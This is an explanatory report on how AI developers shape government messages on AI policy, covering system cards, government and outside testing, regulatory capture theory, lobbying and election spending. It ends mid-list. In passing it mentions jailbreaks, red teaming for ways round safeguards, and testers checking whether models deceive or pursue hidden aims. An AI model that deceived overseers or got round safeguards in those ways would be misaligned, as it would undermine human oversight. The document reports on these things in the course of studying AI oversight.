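# How AI companies influence government messages on AI policy, and the case for independent public testing of AI systems

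## Developers, government testers and outside testers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are among the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train AI models and decide when, and to whom, to release them. These models are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the group changes as new models come out.

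Governments want to know what AI models can do, in particular whether one could help someone break into a power company's network or make a biological weapon. Much of what they know comes from the developers, who have access to a model before anyone else and hold the records of how they built and tested it. The same companies lobby governments over how to regulate AI.

### Safety claims, system cards and evaluations

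A safety claim is a developer's statement about what its model can do, how the model behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers make many of these claims in a system card, the document that they publish with a model to report their tests and safeguards. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, whose summary contains claims of each sort:

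- On ability, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons (a level it labels CB-1) but not of novel ones (CB-2).
- On behaviour, it reports that Opus 5.5, working as an agent with software tools and without the extra safeguards of the commercial product, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared.
- On safeguards, it states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a jailbreak being a way of putting requests that gets round a model's restrictions.

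The second of these is unflattering, and Anthropic also reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. A system card is therefore more than advertising. But the developer chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and words the results, and some of its claims rest on material that customers never see. For instance, Anthropic states in the same summary that its "internal measures" do not show AI doubling the pace of its own research and development in a sustained way, a claim that nobody can check by using the product.

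Such claims are based on evaluations, which are planned tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, with a stated way of scoring. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes the main methods. In an automated evaluation, software gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a second model may mark the answers against a rubric written by experts. An agent evaluation gives the model tools and a longer job, such as finding a piece of text (the "flag") that the testers have hidden on a target computer. This is easy to score because the model either finds the flag or does not. In red teaming, which is slower, specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities and for ways round its safeguards. In a human uplift study, testers compare how well people do a task with the model's help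 and with existing tools such as internet search.

A low score on any of these tests is hard to interpret, because a tester who words the questions badly or gives the model the wrong tools can miss an ability that a determined attacker would find. The institute also has little time, since it has to fit its testing in before a release. It estimated that a light automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that the deepest testing takes several weeks. At some point before February 2025, it judged the science too young for outside testers to certify a system as safe.

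### From an internal test to an official statement

In April 2026 a safety claim by Anthropic became the subject of official British warnings within about a week. The claim concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic's staff had found to be unusually good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. According to the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and that all the leading browsers and operating systems were affected. At this stage only Anthropic could check the whole claim. It worked with a group of companies to patch the flaws, and a company can confirm a flaw in its own software once told about it. But confirming individual flaws does not establish how many there are or how much people helped the model find them.

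Anthropic then announced the model on 7 April with a 244-page system card, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, but released the model only to a closed network of partners, not to the public. Anyone could now read the claim and look for gaps in the reasoning, but outside Anthropic, only those partners and the government testers given access by the company could run the model to check the results.

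A source told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials and industry figures on the model's capabilities before its release, and Digital Watch reports briefings in Britain too. A private briefing is the hardest step for outsiders to check, since only those present know what the company said and left out. Officials can check the company's claims only if their government has access to the model and people who know how to test it.

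City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying that the government's institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos and found it the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber". Mythos was also the first model to complete the institute's cyber range, a simulated network on which testers let a model attempt an attack. The institute published its evaluation, so specialists could examine the method even though most could not repeat the test.

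On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders in an open letter that new AI models were becoming capable of work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* connects the letter with Anthropic's announcement the week before, though it also reports that the ministers were reinforcing long-standing advice. The order of events does not prove that the company's claim caused the letter. The link is clearer in a letter that the communications regulator Ofcom sent to operators of essential services a week later. It cites Anthropic's announcement and then the institute's evaluation, a published test that recipients could look up.

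This is a fairly good case, because a state body tested the developer's claim before the government spoke. But the test supported only part of the claim. A model's progress through a simulated network is evidence that it is good at attacks, but it doesn't measure the number of flaws in real browsers and operating systems. The wording also changed as the result was reported. Ofcom described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models and, in the next sentence, as a clear escalation. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the ministers' letter, gives the institute's finding as "substantially more" capability. Readers need to consult the evaluation itself to learn how large the increase was.

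### Who does the testing

Developers run most of the evaluations in their system cards. A developer knows its model best and can test it at any stage of training, but it also has a product to sell. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), Anthropic called its own testing regime insufficient because such a regime relies on decisions by a single private company.

Developers also hire contractors, and Anthropic said it had paid several firms, including Gryphon Scientific, to build tests for its systems. A contractor brings expertise that the developer may lack. Its work counts as third-party testing, meaning testing by a body that is neither the developer nor its customer, but the developer still chooses the firm, sets the task and pays for the work.

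Anthropic's essay lists private firms, universities and governments as possible testers. For the purposes of the argument over AI policy, testing is independent when the developer does not control the choice of tester, the questions, the payment or the publication of results. Much third-party testing does not meet that standard. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. They add that most third-party assessments use only public information and products.

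Five testing bodies matter most in what follows:

- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has built up its testing team since November 2023 and was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
- CAISSI is the US Commerce Department's testing centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and now has the name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to NIST it leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security and also serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government.
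- METR is an American non-profit best known for measuring how long a task AI systems can complete by themselves.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive their users or developers or pursue hidden aims.
- Transluce is an American non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI systems work and behave.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for more outside auditing, and its many co-authors include staff of the last three, who might carry out that auditing.

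Their work already appears in developers' documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes external evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research alongside the company's own results. Outside testers can also reach conclusions that are in tension with a developer's. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary of November 2026, the blogger thezvi compared Anthropic's position on the pace of its research with METR's estimate that AI was speeding up that research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate does not refute Anthropic's September statement, because it concerns a different internal model from Opus 5.5 and 1.9 is below the company's threshold of 2. But it is close enough to 2 that whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold may depend on who does the measuring.

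### Two senses of "public" testing

People who call for public testing of AI may mean testing that a public body runs, or testing whose results the public can read. Testing often fits only one of these descriptions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and had expected no 2026 model to break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute ran the models without their cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe the product that customers use, and it presented them as a lower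 bound on what the models could do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up and told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Two weeks before the report, OpenAI had said in a system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so readers could compare the company's claim with the government's result.

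The US government tests AI models, but the public now learns little about the results. NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. An official who relies on one of these evaluations may be better informed than one who relies on a system card, but nobody outside government can tell. When a non-profit such as METR publishes an evaluation, the public can read the result, although no public body took part. When a contractor reports confidentially to the developer that hired it, no public body takes part and the public cannot read the result.

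### Testing by agreement

Most pre-release testing by either government depends on the developer's consent. Testers need the unreleased model, and often a version with weaker safeguards, which only the developer can supply. The American arrangement dates from August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. The two older agreements stayed in force on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

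Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that all of this is voluntary. The White House completed another voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Private testers' access is no more secure. The Associated Press notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives have both promoted outside evaluation, can limit what evaluators see or choose not to use them at all.

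Governments therefore learn about frontier models largely from companies with a stake in what governments conclude, and they check that information largely with those companies' permission. How much do AI companies influence what governments say about AI? Would testing by outsiders give governments and the public a better basis for judging AI?

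## Industry influence and regulatory capture

Like companies in other industries, AI companies meet officials, comment on draft rules and hire lobbyists, and some of their input improves policy. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's efforts steer its regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Capture is easy to allege because companies usually have a motive for it. Proving it is much harder, and scholars disagree about what counts as proof.

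### Stigler's theory of regulation

The best-known theory of capture comes from the Chicago economist Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that the state can coerce in ways a company cannot, such as taxing people or forbidding a rival to open, so an industry with enough political strength will try to use that power. It might ask for a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler thought control over entry was often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then take a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

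Stigler gave another, more detailed example, the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He found that the limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railway journeys were longer (so trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

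Voters put up with rules that benefit a few people and spread the costs over many, because few voters have much at stake in any one rule. Engstrom (2013) describes the classic account, in which the few who benefit have more reason to fight for such a rule than the many who share its costs, and find it easier to organise.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler also allowed for rules that hurt an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but called them exceptional. A ProMarket commentary lists the words "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses, because evidence from a few industries cannot support such a general claim.

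### A stricter test

Stigler identified capture by looking at who gained. He later wrote that the "truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. But as the economist Roger Noll observed, every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, even where no capture occurred.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote both remarks and propose a higher standard. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly turned from the public interest towards the industry's interest by the intent and action of the industry itself. Someone who alleges capture should therefore do the following:

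- state what the public interest is in the case at hand, in a form that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Under this definition, an industry's benefit from a rule is "deeply insufficient" as evidence of capture. Officials may have made a mistake, drifted from their original purpose, or written a rule that serves the public and also suits the industry. Evidence of a motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss cite a much-quoted letter of 1892, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it could be made useful to the railways. The letter is evidence only that one interested observer expected the railways to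 capture the commission, though scholars have treated it as evidence that they did. Carpenter and Moss find proof of the industry's intent and action elusive even for Stigler's airline regulator, which they consider perhaps the best-documented American case.

The same caution applies to AI policy. Suppose an AI company asks a government to drop a proposed testing requirement, and the government drops it. The company may have applied pressure. But officials may also have decided against the requirement before the company asked, or the company may have shown them that the test didn't work. The outcome matches the company's wishes in all three cases. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs to know what the officials planned before the request, what the company sent them and what other advice they had.

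The public interest is the hardest part of the test to define. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure it by what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or by economists' calculations of welfare. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that researchers could look to statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld, and ask whether industry has pulled policy away from them. This approach is practical for drugs or banking but less useful for the US government's testing of frontier AI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) reports that no statute sets out the responsibilities of CAISI (renamed CAISSI this autumn). Without a statutory purpose, critics have to supply and defend their own view of the public interest.

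Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped, or if both the rule and its agency were replaced. Capture can also reduce regulation, whereas Stigler supposed it would produce more. In what they call corrosive capture, companies get rules weakened or get officials to enforce them weakly. A plausible example comes from the 1990s and early 2000s, when two federal banking agencies stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders.

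### Capture without intent

Requiring intent excludes a form of influence that other scholars regard as capture. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a party can gain control of a decision through the quantity and complexity of what it submits. American agencies are legally required to consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and commenters don't have to be brief. A well-funded company can send technical studies, follow-up memoranda and petitions for years. Agency staff struggle to keep up, and public-interest groups drop out if they cannot afford experts to read all the material, so the company wins whatever the merits of its case.

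Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist pressure and even when companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the unintended version isn't capture. The disagreement matters less for deciding what to fix than for deciding whom to blame, because an agency overwhelmed by paperwork needs help with it either way. But a critic who relies on Wagner's concept needs further evidence to accuse a company of bad faith.

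Wagner defines information capture as communication well beyond what the message needs, in a process where others must respond to it or lose. Length alone does not meet that definition. System cards, for example, can be very long, and outside testers generally want more detail from developers.

Cultural capture is even less tangible. Engstrom describes it as a "creeping colonization of ideas", through which an industry gets regulators to think as it does. Officials who work closely with one industry may adopt its assumptions and vocabulary without noticing. Carpenter and Moss accept that this may be increasingly important, particularly for deregulation, because firms can unite more easily behind a call for fewer rules than behind a rule that favours some of them. But they still ask for evidence that firms deliberately shaped the intellectual climate for their own benefit and at the public's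 expense. This is hard to prove, since officials may share a company's view because of its influence, because they trained in the same field, or because the evidence supports it.

### What policy experts told interviewers

Two studies have looked for these processes in AI policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They identified these channels of influence most often:

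| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Win deference through technical or social standing | 7 |
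| Media capture | Influence coverage through sponsorship and personal ties | 7 |

Interviewees described agenda-setting in which companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and ran workshops on which risks deserve attention. They also mentioned developers' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which can become the starting point for official rules. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful. OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models was an example of information management.

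Wagner's form of capture hardly came up. One interviewee mentioned the many industry comments on NIST's framework for managing AI risk, and Wei and colleagues call this at most a limited example. (They use "information capture" more broadly than Wagner does, to cover agenda-setting and information management too.)

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Their main worry was weak or absent regulation, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture if industry brought it about against the public interest. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One dismissed the idea that regulation would keep rivals out of a business where training a model can cost a billion dollars.

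Interviews suit this subject because much lobbying leaves no public record, and anonymity lets people describe dinners and private meetings that they would not discuss under their own names. Interviews can show which channels exist and how experienced people think they work, but not how often companies use each channel or how often it changes a decision. Of the 17 interviewees, 15 cited agenda-setting and 10 cited academic capture, but this does not mean that agenda-setting moves policy more. Showing interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which ones mattered may also have affected the counts.

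The choice of interviewees also limits the results. Wei and colleagues did not draw a random sample, and they approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI, so the companies' own account of their motives is missing. They set out to study harmful influence and left aside cases in which industry might have improved policy, so we cannot establish from their findings whether industry influence does more harm than good. They also conducted the interviews before the United States, Britain or the EU had enforced any rules on general-purpose AI, and they expect that influence may change as rules come in.

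### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, such as lobbying; conflicts of interest, such as officials who take jobs in the industry; market power; breaking or bending the law; and influence over research and public debate. Two members of the team then read each of 100 news articles separately, marked the mechanisms they saw and settled their differences by discussion. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

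The team also found arguments accompanying these mechanisms in 49 articles. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15. Next were appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an AI race, and then appeals to competitiveness, in 12.

These totals depend heavily on where the articles came from. Twenty-five were drawn at random from the experts' own collection of reports they considered relevant to capture. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3% of those from Reuters. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. Neither set measures how much lobbying took place, and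 such gaps would be expected if people collect articles about lobbying because the subject interests them, while a news agency covering a summit mostly reports announcements.

The readers also often disagreed. Before discussing their answers, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one mechanism in common in another 44, and none in common in the remaining 35. Some differences were oversights, and others came from unclear definitions. For instance, one reader labelled a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of government, and the team dropped the label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat. Discussion of this kind improves the final labels, and the team left out any they could not agree on. Even so, careful readers using the same codebook can interpret the same news story differently,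 so a single commentator's confident judgement deserves some suspicion.

Some of the 249 instances may also not be regulatory capture. The list includes disregard for existing law and hype about technology. A company can infringe copyright or exaggerate what its product does without changing any regulation, and Carpenter and Moss would not count either as capture unless it did. The list also includes a government's adoption of industry framing, meaning that officials repeat the industry's positions or play down everyone else's. A news story can show that a minister and a company used similar language, but it rarely shows which of them used it first or whether the minister had other reasons.

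Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure the extent of capture, its causes, or its effects on regulatory outcomes. Yet they call on policymakers to treat the extent and breadth of capture as an emergency. Their count of articles does not support that call, though other evidence may. Their list of mechanisms has a more modest use as a guide to what investigators should look for.

### When the industry is right

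Wei and colleagues state that a company has not captured a government if it persuades that government to adopt a policy that benefits the public. The British warnings about AI and cyberattacks in April 2026 look like an example. Anthropic may well have gained from the attention to Mythos Preview, but UK AISI had tested the model before ministers spoke, and businesses that patched their systems as a result were better protected. Anthropic's influence and possible gain would be capture only if there had also been a shift away from the public interest.

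Most cases are less clear, because officials seldom have a published test to rely on. Shapiro's *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* contrasts the 2010 BP oil spill, where regulators under heavy industry influence had plainly failed to protect the public, with cases in which an agency adopts a policy the industry favours and the merits are harder to judge. A company can also be right about a danger but propose a remedy out of self-interest. For example, a developer could correctly warn that AI models help hackers, then propose a licence that only the largest developers could afford. Officials who confirmed the warning would still need to assess the licence.

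True statements can also draw attention away from other subjects. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained that attention to text and image generation let the use of AI in policing and surveillance go ignored. To call this capture, one would have to argue that the public interest required different priorities, and then show that companies had worked to prevent them.

### When companies support rules that bind them

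Developers sometimes ask for regulation. Anthropic has argued that AI policy should include third-party testing, which would apply to its own models. Stigler's theory suggests a possible motive, which is that a large company can absorb the cost of compliance and a small rival can't. Interviewees gave Wei and colleagues other explanations. A company may sincerely put public safety first. It may want credit for good behaviour while a competitor is unpopular. Or it may already do what the law would require, so the law would change little for it but force competitors to catch up.

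A rule can protect the public while also protecting large firms. According to the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about American drug approval and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010. Both had a public purpose, and both imposed costs that large firms could bear more easily than small ones. If drug approval still leaves patients better off than no approval, a critic could allege at most weak capture, and would need evidence that large firms had deliberately shaped the rules to burden small ones.

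Continued industry support for a rule does not prove regulatory capture. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had met them, and he inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also last because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public likes it. A company's requests during drafting would be more informative. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If a developer praises a testing law in speeches but asks legislators to remove its penalties, the request is better evidence of its aims.

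Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written specially for AI will tend to entrench the big technology companies, which are likely to shape them, and that courts should mostly apply general laws on matters such as fraud and harm. The risk is real, and general law has the advantage that no single industry wrote it. But the argument holds only if the likely capture of an AI law would harm the public more than the law would benefit it. Carpenter and Moss warn against finding some capture and concluding that regulation should be abolished, particularly since companies can also use their influence to remove rules that the public needs.

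### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the models went offline. This is hard to describe as capture by the regulated company, since the controls restricted Anthropic's own models. However, the account in Transformer, a newsletter funded primarily by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, suggests that companies may still have influenced the decision.

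The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer reports that it came out of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president. They included his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders whom the article does not name. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, apparently had less influence. Bessent and Wiles afterwards pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, kept pushing for demands friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views.

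CAISI had a minor role in these events. Its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on what the technology could do, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that their evaluations had little effect on the outcome.

We lack most of the evidence needed to show that Anthropic's rivals used the government against it. That could count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, which covers action by part of an industry as well as by the whole. We would need to know which business leaders spoke to the president or his advisers, what they asked for and whether it changed anybody's mind. We would also need to judge whether the restrictions served the public, which depends on how dangerous the models were. CAISI's results might have helped with this, but the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments that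 same month.

Other explanations fit the reported facts about as well. Officials may have had good reasons to fear the models. The administration's hostility to Anthropic may also have played a part, since Transformer cites it as one reason the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher from the leadership of CAISI in April, four days after he started. Anthropic's own influence may have contributed to the pressure to restore access. The published evidence shows that advisers and business leaders had more say than the government's technical experts, but not that any company captured the decision.

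### The case for letting companies in

Governments trying to avoid capture still need to talk to AI companies, because developers know things about their models that nobody else does. Wei and colleagues describe some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise and a clearer view of what companies are doing. Companies also have reasons to want rules that work, because a badly designed rule costs them money without making anyone safer. Birhane and colleagues, who are far more critical of the industry, agree that democratic regulators should consider its concerns, provided they put the public's first.

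When companies share their expertise with policymakers, they also promote their own interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave legislators both useful information and points that suited the company, and the legislators had to work out which was which. The same interviewee said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else, and compared this to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. A debate about which risks society should accept can then become a technical one that only engineers seem qualified to settle.

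Governments can reasonably keep taking the companies' evidence while making sure that officials can check it and hear from others. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical staff in government and civil society, and non-industry funding for researchers. They also favour more disclosure, although most of their interviewees doubted it would be enough to curb the industry's influence. Wider consultation takes time, which is a drawback when the technology changes every few months. But the timing of access may matter as much as the amount. An executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage is probably the earliest, before a proposal exists on paper, because it determines what the draft will look like.

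## How company positions reach official policy texts

An official policy text usually begins as an idea in a meeting and goes through several drafts before an agency or minister publishes it. A company can influence it at any stage. It might describe a problem to officials before drafting begins, suggest wording for a draft, comment on a published proposal, or help elect the legislators who will vote on it. Some of these activities leave public records and others leave almost none, so the best-documented channels may not be the most effective.

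### Lobbying

American companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter what they spent, which subjects they raised and which bodies they contacted. For the third quarter of 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic had spent $1.6 million in the first quarter, also a record at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Added to the half-year totals that PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) takes from the Financial Times, the third-quarter figures bring Anthropic's spending for the first nine months to about $5.6 million and OpenAI's to about $3.75 million. Meta spent $5.9 million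 in the third quarter alone, more than either company spent in nine months, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the third-quarter lobbying total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), but the amounts listed above add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method. A different method would make the companies harder to compare, but it wouldn't raise the sum of what they reported, so the lower figure is safer.

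For the largest companies, these totals include much lobbying unrelated to AI. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student research paper from Georgetown University, Dinesh counted the bills on which companies disclosed lobbying in 2024 and checked which had titles that mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes. Meta lobbied on 43 bills, 11 of which had such titles, and Microsoft on 126, 30 of which did. Every bill on OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists was about AI. A title search misses AI clauses in bills on other subjects, such as defence, so the true share for the large companies is probably higher. Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

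Lobbyists can change a text directly by suggesting an amendment to the congressional staff who draft a bill or by persuading an agency to drop a clause. Lobbying filings list the subjects of such conversations but not what the company asked for. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that in the third quarter OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity evaluations of frontier models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. It contacted Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department, among others. The filing would look the same whether OpenAI wanted stricter evaluations, looser ones, or evaluations run by a different agency.

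### Election spending

In the 2026 midterm elections, the AI industry's money went to both sides of the debate over regulation through two opposing networks of super PACs, which are committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. This spending does not support the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

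| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules and no conflicting state laws | Stronger safeguards and a larger role for the states |
| Backers | Investors Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spent on primaries, to 20 October | About $26 million | $32.1 million* |
| Spent on general election, to 20 October | About $8 million | $6.9 million* |
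| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

*All groups that favour stronger safeguards.

CNBC calculated the October figures from federal filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The later totals and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Neither set covers everything. According to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money, Leading the Future has an arm called Build American AI that campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors.

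Public First has a similar non-profit, Public First Action, which received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. The condition limits how the gift itself can be used, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigning.

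Election spending influences official texts less directly than lobbying does. A legislator who fears attack ads may leave a clause out of a bill without any company asking. Spending can also change who writes the bills. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws and may now draft federal ones. NDTV Profit notes that opponents of regulation have the easier job in Congress because they need to block a bill at only one stage, while supporters must get it through both chambers and avoid a veto.

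The results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Many of the 41 winning candidates that Leading the Future backed ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI safety law, lost 39% to 35%. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, but another committee spent about $15 million in his favour, so money alone does not explain the result. Campaign spending also does not guarantee that a politician will support the funders' positions. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

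### Written comments

Federal agencies request written comments on guidance and strategy documents as well as proposed rules. Companies use comments to suggest exact wording, supply figures that support a particular threshold, or warn that a clause won't work in practice. Wagner saw a danger of information capture in this process.

In the November preprint *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined who supplies the evidence. They found 40 federal dockets (the public files for individual rules or requests for information) that dealt with AI and led to some government response. These had received 13,698 comments. The team removed comments shorter than two pages, copies from mass campaigns and some other material, leaving 2,664. They then used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had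 labelled by hand.

When they compared comments of equal length, businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation:

- trade associations and coalitions cited about 1.7 times as many sources as businesses;
- government bodies cited about 2.2 times as many;
- civil society organisations cited about 2.3 times as many;
- universities cited 2.4 times as many.

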